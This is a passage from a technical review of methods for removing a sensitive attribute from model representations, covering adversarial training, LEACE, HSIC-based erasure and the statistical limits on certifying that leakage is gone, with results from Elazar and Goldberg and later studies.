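Hore and Barber bound the total variation distance between the groups differently, by adding a little random noise to Z. If the total steepness of each group's density is finite and known, the noise can hide only a limited part of the true distance, in proportion to the amount of noise. The remaining error comes from estimating the noisy distributions. The bound they give on this error shrinks as N^(−1/(d+2)) if the noisy representations have a finite average squared length.

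| Dimensions of Z | Samples needed to keep the cell method's third term below 0.01 nats, with ten intervals per side | Growth in sample size needed to halve the noise method's error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 8 times |
| 3 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 10 | 10¹² | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² | 5 × 10³⁰ times |

These figures apply to methods that must work for every sufficiently smooth distribution. Far less data may be enough when the representations are concentrated near a low-dimensional surface.

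A smoothness assumption also makes tests of conditional independence usable, with a similar tradeoff. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the distribution of one variable changes by at most L per unit of the conditioning variable, in a standard distance between distributions. The auditor groups cases into bins of width h on the conditioning variable and shuffles the other variable's values within each bin. The false-alarm rate is at most α + Lh√(2n), where α is the test's nominal level and n is the sample size.

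With L = 1 and 10,000 cases, keeping the excess below one percentage point requires bins no wider than 0.00007. If the conditioning variable is one number spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 3,500 pairs of cases share a bin, so the test has cases to shuffle. With two such numbers, the expected number of pairs falls to 0.25, and with four it is about one billionth. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because the bins have to shrink as the sample grows.

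#### Can anyone check the assumption?

The data cannot confirm the assumption. Pichler and colleagues stress that such regularity conditions "are not subject to empirical verification". In the cell example, the overall distribution of Z is perfectly flat, and a sample of 10,000 does not reveal that the two groups' separate distributions are jagged.

Inspecting the network instead of the data is more promising, because developers know the weights and can calculate how fast the output changes with the input, but a smooth encoder does not guarantee a smooth distribution of Z. For example, dividing a one-dimensional Z by 1,000 makes the encoder's output change more slowly but makes the density of Z 1,000 times taller and a million times steeper. The shape of the density also depends on the distribution of inputs, which is unknown.

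For a language model, the assumption is strictly false. A fixed encoder without added noise turns each text into one vector, so Z consists of separate points and has no density. If no two texts get the same vector, the vector identifies the text and therefore its length. I(Z;S) then equals H(S), its maximum, no matter how long the developer trained with a penalty. The trace of length may be too faint for any later stage to use, but the data processing inequality doesn't guarantee that it is.

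Developers can ensure smoothness by design instead of assuming it. Pichler and colleagues note that adding Gaussian noise of a fixed size to a variable puts a known limit on how steep its density can be. Certificates based on blurred total variation distance rely on such noise. Other certificates restrict Z to a small set of codes so that its values recur in the sample. In both cases, the later stages must receive only the noisy or coded version, which also carries less information about quality.

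## What happened when fairness researchers removed attributes with adversaries?

Fairness researchers were removing attributes years before statisticians proved most of these limits. They often used adversarial training, which doesn't require estimating mutual information or assuming smoothness. It usually reduces leakage, but classifiers trained afterwards have repeatedly recovered attributes that the adversary could no longer predict.

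### How the training works

A task head predicts Y from Z while the adversary predicts S from Z. If L_adv is the adversary's average logarithmic loss, training pulls in two directions:

adversary: minimise L_adv

encoder and task head: minimise L_task − λ · L_adv

Many systems train the encoder against the adversary using gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky proposed in 2015 for adapting models to data from a new source. A gradient gives the direction in which to change a layer's parameters to raise or lower the loss. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the encoder's output, Z, forward unchanged, but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ during the backward pass. The same training step therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder to make the adversary worse.

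For a fixed encoder, the lowest loss any adversary can reach is H(S|Z). If the adversary always reached it, the encoder would be minimising L_task − λH(S|Z), which differs from L_task + λI(Z;S) only by a constant, so adversarial training would be equivalent to an exact mutual information penalty. If some representation independent of S also served the task as well as any other, the optimum would have I(Z;S) = 0, and no adversary could predict S better with Z than without it.

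Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey applied the idea to fairness in 2015, using images and tables of personal data. Xie and colleagues used gradient reversal in 2017 for fair classification and for translation from several languages. Madras and colleagues then connected the adversary's accuracy to the parity gap.

### What a fresh classifier found

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training had removed demographic information. They used two collections of tweets. In the first, an earlier project had inferred each author's race from location and wording, so the labels were closely tied to dialect. The second came from 436 Twitter users, and annotators had determined each user's age group and gender from their profile. One task was to predict whether a tweet's emoji had been positive or negative, and the other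 was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Neither task had an inherent connection with race, age or gender.

The training sets had about 160,000 tweets each. Elazar and Goldberg balanced them so that each attribute's two values were equally common within each task label. Guessing an attribute therefore scores 50%, and hiding it need not hurt performance on the task. The encoder was a small recurrent network, and the adversary had one hidden layer.

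During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations. In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% when training ended. An attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training | Task accuracy without and with it |
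|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed between 16% and 59% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. Sampling error aside, an attacker accuracy of 63.1% means that someone using the representation could still make positive decisions for the two groups at rates 26 percentage points apart.

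Overfitting does not explain the result. If the encoder had removed the attribute only from the tweets it was trained on, an attacker trained and tested on tweets from that set should have scored 50%, but such attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker predicting race in the emoji task scored 59.7%, slightly better than before.

#### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries with different random starting points reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the emoji task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. Larger adversaries had inconsistent effects. For age, increasing the adversary's hidden layer from 300 to 500 units reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.3%, but with 5,000 units it was 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary.

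Strengthening the adversarial training also made it unstable. With λ = 5, the emoji classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Deeper adversaries, dropout, periodic resets of the adversary's weights and a head start for the adversary did not improve on these results. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment strongly associated, as they might be in real data, the attacker still reached 58.6% accuracy under the best setting.

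#### Does the leakage carry over to new data?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, attackers still beat chance on tweets by authors absent from the training data, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. But on other Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, most of the same attackers' scores were close to 50%, and the highest was 55.1%, for age in blogs. Attackers trained on an encoder that had no adversarial training transferred just as poorly.

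This weakens the claim that the encoder had learned general signs of gender and age, but it does less to support adversarial training as a way to remove attributes. Barrett and colleagues did not train new attackers on the new samples, which a consumer with labelled data could do, and they did not test race, where the original leakage was largest. They also describe their results as separate from the finding that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

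### Why defeating the adversary is not enough

The adversary's loss, like that of the network in CLUB, equals H(S|Z) + ε, where ε is the average divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities of S given Z. The encoder can raise this loss by removing information about S, which raises H(S|Z), or by hiding that information from the adversary, which raises ε. The reversed gradient rewards both equally. Training in effect lowers H(S) − L_adv, the Barber-Agakov lower bound on I(S;Z), but Gupta and colleagues' parity theorem needs an upper bound.

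Hiding the information can even raise the adversary's loss more than removing it. Suppose Z is +1 when S = 1 and −1 when S = 0, and the adversary has learned this rule with 90% confidence. Its loss is 0.11 nats. Making Z random would raise the loss to 1.20, but swapping the two signs would raise it to 2.30, because the adversary would be confidently wrong every time. The swap removes no information about S, since I(Z;S) stays at 0.69 nats. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder can swap the signs back. An adversary that is right half the time over such a cycle appears to be guessing, even though a new classifier trained on any one version of the encoder would be right every time.

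Real encoders change gradually and have many coordinates, so this is a caricature, but it shows why an attacker can outperform an adversary with the same architecture. The attacker trains to convergence on a fixed encoder, while the adversary gets only a few updates before the encoder changes again. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in a reimplementation of Xie and colleagues' method. The encoder and adversary got stuck at a point where the adversary predicted the attribute badly, but a classifier trained afterwards predicted it easily.

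Another cause is that some clues are rare. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten attackers and compared tweets that nearly all of them classified correctly with tweets on which they split evenly. Words found only in the first set were significantly less common in the training data. When a word appears only a few times, the adversary has few chances to learn what it reveals, and the encoder gets few updates to hide it.

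The instability has also discouraged some researchers from using adversarial training. *BLIND* (2022) reports that it proved "highly unstable and impractical" early in that project, and cites later erasure methods as better at preventing leakage.

### A penalty without an adversary

Moyer and colleagues replaced the adversary with an upper bound on mutual information. Because the encoder computes Z from X alone, I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S). They expanded the last term and replaced an unknown entropy with the loss of a decoder, a network that reconstructs X from Z and S:

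I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + E[−ln p(X|Z,S)]

The first term rewards the encoder for storing little, and the last rewards it for storing enough to reconstruct the input. Since the decoder receives S separately, storing S in Z worsens the first term without improving reconstruction.

Suppose X consists of two independent fair coin flips, S and a quality bit Q, so H(X|S) is 0.69 nats. If Z = Q, I(Z;X) is 0.69, a good decoder makes no errors, and the bound is zero. If Z contains both bits, I(Z;X) is 1.39 and the bound is 0.69, which is exactly the leakage. A bad decoder makes the bound too high, unlike a bad adversary, which makes the estimated leakage too low.

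However, developers can't report a value for the bound, because it includes H(X|S), the entropy of entire census records or images within each group, which nobody knows. Moyer and colleagues drop this term because it is constant during training, so they can minimise the bound but can't show that it is small. They also approximate I(Z;X) by comparing pairs of examples within each training batch.

The researchers tested the method on two standard datasets. They tried to hide gender in Adult, which has 45,222 US census records, and age group in German, which has 1,000 credit records. They then trained new classifiers on the finished representations and compared the results with those of two earlier methods, Xie and colleagues' adversarial method and the variational fair autoencoder, which penalises differences between the groups' average representations.

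| | Adult, accuracy for gender | Adult, task accuracy | German, accuracy for age group | German, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 67.5% | 75.2% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 88.2% | 84.2% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 88.8% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | 77.6% | 84.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |

On Adult, the new method leaked much less at the same task accuracy, but its leakage was still ten points above the baseline. On German, the adversarial method did no better at the task than always guessing the larger class, and its representation still revealed people's age group.

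Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and they acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker. They did reproduce the low leakage reported for the variational fair autoencoder, but only with the original attacker, a linear model (logistic regression). More powerful attackers recovered much more information about the removed attribute.

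### Information that a particular attacker can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the attacker into a definition. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain shape. The usable information in Z about S is the amount by which seeing Z lowers the best loss available within that family:

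I_V(Z→S) = min_V E[−ln f(S)] − min_V E[−ln f(S|Z)]

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if the family V contains every possible predictor, but it can be far lower if V is smaller. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a feature in a highly nonlinear form.

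Xu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, earlier adversarial methods minimise the information usable by whatever family the adversary belongs to. This is a much weaker goal than minimising mutual information, because usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Processing can create it, for example by decrypting a message or comparing two bits that reveal S only in combination. Linear classifiers can use none of the information in the original pair of bits, but they can use all 0.69 nats after a later layer has compared them. So even if an encoder defeats every linear adversary, someone who adds one more layer could still recover S.

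Xu and colleagues tested this on the Adult, German and Heritage datasets. They trained encoders against several families of neural networks and attacked each encoder with every family. Leakage was usually lowest when the attacker came from the family used in training. Evaluating a representation only with classifiers from that family would therefore make it look fairer than it is.

In return, usable information is easier to measure. If every log-probability in the family lies between −B and B, then for N samples and any data distribution, the estimate is within

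4R + 2B√((2/N) ln(1/δ))

of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where R measures how flexible the family is. If predicted probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, B is 4.6. With 100,000 samples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.08 nats, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 6 million samples. The bound also assumes that someone has found the best predictor in the family for the sample. That is feasible for linear models, but nobody can normally confirm it for a neural network.

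### The best case for adversaries

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, report much better results with Adversarial Scrubber, which adds a small network, the scrubber, after a BERT encoder. The main loss maximises the entropy of the adversary's predictions, making it uncertain rather than wrong. This removes the reward for swapping signs. They also tried a loss that lowers the probability the adversary gives to the correct answer. With two-valued attributes, the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the opposite value, and a new classifier could still recover the attribute. They used that loss only on the one dataset with three gender categories.

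Fairness researchers proved that the trained model does not leak the attribute if three main conditions hold: the adversary's loss is convex in its parameters, meaning that it has no misleading local minima; training converges; and the adversary is the best possible predictor of the attribute. The first and last conditions are hard to meet together. A single linear layer has a convex loss but misses nonlinear leakage. A large network can detect more, but its loss is not convex. The last condition also assumes away the main problem, because the best possible adversary has ε = 0.

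The experimental evidence is stronger. The researchers used eight datasets of dialogue, tweets and biographies, and trained new classifiers to recover gender, race or age. They measured the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For attributes with two values, random guessing scores 50. The classifiers scored between 59.0 and 81.7 without an adversary, and between 40.7 and 58.2 with one. Performance on the main task barely changed on most datasets. With two adversaries, the method could hide age and gender together.

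The worst remaining leak was of race, in the same tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used. Classifiers initially predicted race from BERT's representation with 81.2% accuracy, and scrubbing reduced this to 58.2%. Elazar and Goldberg had reduced accuracy to 54.8% with five adversaries, but their weaker encoder contained less information about race to begin with. The encoder's output, one step before the scrubber's, was less well protected, and new classifiers still predicted race from it with an F1 score of 69.7. All these scores come from one type of small neural network with default settings, so other classifiers might predict race more accurately.

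### Results from 2026

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, using an adversary to hide sex, tissue, measuring platform and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates that trained the encoder to hide these attributes. The adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, as intended.

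Even with the extra updates and a large adversary, logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of information about the attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight increased, though not steadily, so the adversary helped.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too limited, or that the attributes were associated with age, so that hiding them conflicted with the task. The second explanation is plausible for their data, but it can't explain the results on Elazar and Goldberg's balanced datasets, where no such association existed.

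Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, used gradient reversal to try to remove patients' recorded race from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they trained to summarise hospital stays. They targeted the last prompt token's vector, which a hospital might store for later searches or audits. Race had five equally common categories, so guessing would be 20% accurate.

Without an adversary, a linear classifier correctly predicted race from this vector 23.0% of the time. After 1,200 steps of adversarial training, it was correct 20.3% of the time and a small neural network 20.6%, while the summaries lost little quality. This is the best result of the two studies, but the leak was small to begin with. With 2,500 test cases, the 95% interval around the linear classifier's 20.3% is 18.8% to 21.9%.

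The result also did not last. After 2,000 steps the linear classifier was back at 22.7%, so Liu and colleagues chose when to stop training by testing saved versions of the model on separate data. Raising λ from 0.02 to 0.5 still left leakage at 22.8% after 2,000 steps, and the summaries' overlap with human-written ones fell to about half that of the model trained without an adversary.

Other vectors in the same model leaked far more. The average of all the prompt's token vectors, which search systems commonly use, still revealed race about 32% of the time at step 1,200. When Liu and colleagues applied a stronger adversary directly to this average, the lowest leakage they achieved was 30.8%.

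The finished summaries also leaked information about race. A classifier that read only the model's summaries predicted recorded race correctly 29.9% of the time, almost the same as for summaries written by people (29.8%). The model uses its hidden states for every token in the prompt when it writes, so information about race can reach the summary without passing through the cleaned vector. The data processing inequality therefore does not limit the information about race in the summary to what remains in that vector.

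## Does erasing a feature after training work better?

Adversarial training struggles partly because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Concept erasure avoids this by leaving the trained model unchanged and editing its representations. Let X now be the frozen representation and Z the edited version that later stages receive. Because X is fixed, a developer can calculate the best linear eraser exactly, and its guarantee against linear predictors is stronger than any guarantee from adversarial training. Recent methods also leave much less information about the feature that nonlinear predictors can use, but none comes with a proof that a particular trained eraser has removed the feature.

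### Equal averages

The best-known linear method is least-squares concept erasure, introduced in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It gives every group the same average Z. This enforces linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the feature can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the logarithmic loss.

If the groups have the same average Z, a predictor with the score b + w·z can't beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. The groups then also have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score, so always giving that shared score does at least as well. If the averages differ, a predictor can beat the best constant guess by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

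Many edits make the averages equal, including mapping everything to zero. LEACE chooses the one that changes the representations least, in average squared distance, among all linear maps with an added constant. For a binary S and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and μ is the overall average. The formula rescales X so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the direction that separates the averages, and then reverses the rescaling. He and colleagues note that for a binary feature this removes at most one direction, however many coordinates X has.

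Suppose a model represents four equally common answers as points in two dimensions:

| Answer | Length | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| B | Long | (−1, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| C | Short | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D | Short | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The long answers average (1, 0) and the short ones (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0). The coordinates have variances 3.5 and 2.5 and covariance 2.5, so δᵀΣ⁻¹x = 2x₁ − 2x₂ and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 4. LEACE therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate, leaving (x₂, x₂).

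Before erasure, x₁ − x₂ was 1 for every long answer and −1 for every short one, so a linear predictor could identify length perfectly. After erasure, both groups average (0, 0), and no linear predictor of length does better than a constant guess. The average squared change is 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also have made the averages equal, but the average squared change would have been 3.5.

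### Where the linear guarantee ends

In this example LEACE removes no information about length. The long answers are now at ±2 and the short ones at ±1, so a predictor that squares either coordinate identifies the length correctly every time. I(Z;S) is 0.69 nats before and after erasure.

The guarantee doesn't even cover every use of a linear score. A rule that approves answers whose first coordinate exceeds 1.5 approves half of the long answers and none of the short ones, a parity gap of 0.5. LEACE equalises average scores, but the share of answers that pass a threshold also depends on how the scores are spread. He et al. make a similar point about AUROC, which depends on ranking. Suppose short answers always score 0, while long answers score 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. The averages are equal, but a randomly chosen long answer scores below a short one two-thirds of the time.

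A later model can also reveal the feature without anyone training it to. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) studied classifiers that compute a linear score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities. They showed that, under certain assumptions, such a classifier cannot recover the erased feature if it has two classes, but they constructed one with more classes that recovers it indirectly.

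For example, suppose a later model sorts the four answers into three categories, with scores z₁ − 1.5, 0 and −z₁ − 1.5, by choosing the category with the highest score. It puts A in the first category, B in the third, and C and D in the second. Each score has the same average for long answers as for short ones, but anyone who sees the category can tell whether the answer is long or short.

The guarantee is even weaker on new data, because LEACE makes the groups' averages exactly equal only in the sample used to fit it. Suppose X has 768 coordinates, independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1 within each group, and the developer fits LEACE on 10,000 cases split equally between the groups. Sampling error would leave the groups' true averages about 0.55 standard deviations apart, with the difference spread over many coordinates. A linear attacker with enough new data to learn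 that difference would guess the group correctly about 61% of the time. Fitting on a million cases would reduce this to about 51%.

EleutherAI, which maintains the LEACE software, warns that a variant that reads the true value of S during erasure can increase the information about S available to nonlinear predictors. Suppose S is answer length and X is a bit that equals 1 for 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones, so X carries only 0.02 nats about length. Shifting each group to a common average of 0.5 changes the long answers' values to −0.1 and 0.9 and the short answers' values to 0.1 and 1.1. Each value now occurs in only one group, so Z carries 0.69 nats about length. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this increase, because the eraser used S as well as X.

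### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Nonlinear erasure aims for full independence, I(Z;S) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information about X can survive, starting from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S) − I(Z;S|X)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the eraser reads only X, so Z reveals nothing further about S once X is known. The remaining term cannot exceed the uncertainty about X within the groups, so

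I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|S)

For the four answers, H(X) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and H(X|S) is 0.69 nats. An eraser that maps A and C to "high" and B and D to "low" keeps 0.69 nats, which is the limit. LEACE kept all 1.39 nats, including the 0.69 nats about length.

A developer who tolerates some leakage can keep more. The "erasure funnel" ε(u) is the smallest possible leakage for an eraser that keeps at least u nats of information about X. The paper takes its bounds from earlier work on privacy by Flavio Calmon and colleagues:

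max(0, u − H(X|S)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(S;X)/H(X)

With the four answers, keeping 1 nat means leaking at least 0.31 nats about length, and the best eraser leaks no more than 0.50.

#### When an eraser can reach the limit

An eraser reaches the limit only if Z and S together determine X exactly. The paper assumes a finite set of representations, with none shared between groups. To reach the limit, an eraser that gives each input one fixed output must be one-to-one within each group, and each output must have the same probability in every group. The groups' probabilities must therefore match up to relabelling. For example, if long answers have two representations with probabilities of 60% and 40%, short answers must also have two with those probabilities.

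For groups that don't match, the paper proposes a randomised eraser and states that the limit, H(X|S), is out of reach. However, an eraser can reach it in some cases. Suppose long and short answers are equally common, long answers have two equally likely representations, and short answers have only one. An eraser can send the two long representations to "high" and "low" and toss a fair coin for the short one. Its output Z is then independent of length and carries H(X|S), about 0.35 nats, of information about X.

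Z can reach the limit without being useful, because the limit measures the amount of information Z keeps, regardless of what that information is about. Suppose A and C are good answers and B and D are bad. Mapping A and D to "high" and B and C to "low" also keeps 0.69 nats and hides length completely. But "high" now means either a good long answer or a bad short one, so a model can't use Z to predict quality unless it also has the length.

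In tests on artificial three-dimensional points, where the true distributions were available, the paper's erasers reached the limit when the groups matched. LEACE kept much of the original information but leaked the feature. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the feature but lost much of the other information.

The proof no longer guarantees perfect erasure with real representations, because developers have to estimate the distributions. The researchers did this when removing gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's 3,072-coordinate text embeddings. Their erasers leaked less than the alternatives, but they measured leakage with trained classifiers, so the figures are lower bounds on the true leakage.

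### Gradual erasure with kernels

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, extend the zero-covariance idea from coordinates to smooth functions. Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It considers functions of Z and functions of S and adds up the squared covariances between them over a full set of independent directions. On n samples, the estimate is

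HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where K records how similar each pair of Z values is, L does the same for S, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when cases with similar representations tend to share the same value of S. It detects the leak that LEACE left in the four answers, because the square of a coordinate covaries with length.

HSIC computed on the true distribution with a suitable kernel (the function that measures similarity) is zero exactly when Z and S are independent. A small estimate is weaker evidence of independence. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence has a smooth structure, which rules out cases like the ten billion cells. They also approximate the kernel with 1,500 to 6,000 random features, and zero covariance with those features does not imply independence.

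A small HSIC also doesn't limit mutual information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that, with a fixed Gaussian kernel, multiplying every coordinate by a tiny number drives HSIC towards zero but leaves mutual information unchanged. Both research teams rescale their representations to prevent this particular problem, but neither gives a way to convert HSIC into nats or a parity gap.

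Obliviator repeats two steps. First, it trains a small neural network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and S while keeping the output dependent on both the original and current representations and, if available, the task label. Then it looks for smooth functions of that output that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with S, and uses their values as the input to the next round. In a comparison on biographies, a single network trained without repeating these steps stopped improving before it had hidden gender.

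#### What the erasure cost

The gradual procedure lets Akbari and colleagues plot task accuracy against leakage at each stage. In one experiment, they hid race while preserving sentiment in representations of tweets from DeepMoji, a model trained on emoji. They varied how strongly race and sentiment were associated, up to a version in which African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

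| Accuracy of the race classifier | Sentiment accuracy, no association | Sentiment accuracy, 60/40 split | Sentiment accuracy, 70/30 split | Sentiment accuracy, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasure barely reduced accuracy when race and sentiment were not associated, but reduced it greatly when they were strongly associated. Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to biased estimates of HSIC from skewed samples. Another likely cause is the difference in base rates between the racial groups. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, no classifier whose output is independent of race can exceed 70% accuracy on data with the 80/20 split.

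#### What the probes missed

Akbari and colleagues say that Obliviator guards against nonlinear adversaries, and they support this with a broader attack than most earlier work used. For each representation, they trained a neural network three times and a kernel support vector machine, which can draw very intricate boundaries between groups, with seven settings. They then reported the highest accuracy. On BERT representations fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method left accuracy at least 12 points above guessing on each of three datasets, while Obliviator brought it close to guessing.

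Their own tests also show why such results do not prove that the information is gone. After erasure with a single four-layer network, the neural probes did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers compressed the same representation, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the information had remained in a form those probes had failed to learn.

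Akbari and colleagues also tested whether a five-layer network could even memorise gender in its training data. By the end of erasure, its training accuracy had fallen almost to the level of guessing. This makes it less likely that the network had only failed to generalise, but the test covers just one kind of network. They acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

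### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai and colleagues replaced the repeated procedure with a single objective in October 2026. An encoder turns X into a 512-number representation Z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from Z and S. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z,S)

The decoder receives S separately, as in Moyer and colleagues' method, so Z doesn't need to contain it. Good reconstruction shows that Z has kept the rest of X.

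The accompanying theorem assumes that an unobserved variable U contains everything in X except S, that U is independent of S, and that U and S together determine X without ambiguity. If reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of S, then

I(X;Z) = H(X|S) = H(U)

Z therefore reaches the limit on perfect erasure. Simai and colleagues call this "perfect nonlinear guardedness". But protection against adversaries is one of the theorem's premises, and the theorem proves only that Z keeps as much other information as possible.

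A second result covers imperfect reconstruction. If small errors in X correspond to small errors in U, a low reconstruction error means that Z approximately preserves U. This result doesn't require Z to be independent of S, so it doesn't show how much of S remains in Z. Simai and colleagues state that neither theorem shows that training will reach independence.

Developers can also use the decoder to change S and leave the rest alone, for example to turn the representation of a long answer into that of a short one. The proof that this works exactly needs the further assumption that every relabelling of U changes its probabilities. This rules out pairing good long answers with bad short ones, which is possible when good and bad answers are equally common.

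If U stands for quality and S for length, the independence assumption fails whenever longer answers tend to be better. Simai and colleagues simulated such violations by making S depend increasingly on one of three coordinates of U. A probe's accuracy for S stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost fully recoverable from Z, while the associated one became harder to recover as the dependence grew. The eraser thus removed useful information to achieve independence, as expected from the conflict between global and task-conditional erasure.

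#### How well it hid gender and race

The main test used short biographies of people in 28 professions. Always guessing the larger gender group is right 53.7% of the time. The table compares profession accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage. For Obliviator, each range runs from the result of the version without profession labels to the result of the version with them.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
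|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Before erasure, profession accuracy was about 81% with BERT and 85% with DeepSeek. The new method, which doesn't use profession labels, therefore lowered accuracy by several points, far less than Obliviator did. Each method's figures come from the best of five training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic.

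Other classifiers predicted race more accurately in one of the tweet datasets, where guessing is right about 50% of the time. A four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training cases, 57.3%. Sampling error aside, someone could still use the nearest-neighbour classifier to make positive decisions for the two groups at rates about 15 percentage points apart.

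Another experiment shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on how the information is encoded. The researchers used MiMiC, an older method that matches the groups' averages and covariances, to change the hidden states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B from toxic to non-toxic. New probes recovered toxicity from the edited states with 71.3% accuracy. Reversing the edit raised accuracy to 84.9%. Because the edit is reversible, it cannot have removed any information.

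Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly, with permutation tests at the 5% level on separate samples of new tweets.

| Tweets in each sample | Rejections out of 20, mention task | Rejections out of 20, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

Before erasure, every test rejected independence, even with 1,000 tweets. Erasure reduced HSIC at least 67-fold on both tasks, but the 13 and 10 rejections after erasure are still far more than the one false alarm expected in 20 tests. The erased representations therefore still depend on race and do not meet the theorem's independence condition. Elazar and Goldberg's training sets had about 160,000 tweets each, so an attacker with a similar collection would have more than 30 times as many tweets as the largest of these tests used.

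## Under what restrictions can a certificate be issued?

Simai and colleagues' erased representations take continuous values, so nobody could have issued a distribution-free certificate for them even if they had passed every permutation test. A developer who wants a certificate has to restrict what later stages receive, either by replacing the representation with one of a small number of codes, adding random noise of a known size, or releasing only the model's final output.

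### A small set of codes

Jovanović and colleagues set five requirements for a practical certificate and found that earlier guarantees for fair representations each failed at least one.

| Requirement | A guarantee that fails it |
|---|---|
| It holds, with high probability, for the sample the producer actually collected | A bound on the average over all the samples the producer might have collected |
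| It accounts for the finite size of that sample | A bound based on the best possible adversary, which the producer replaces with a small trained network |
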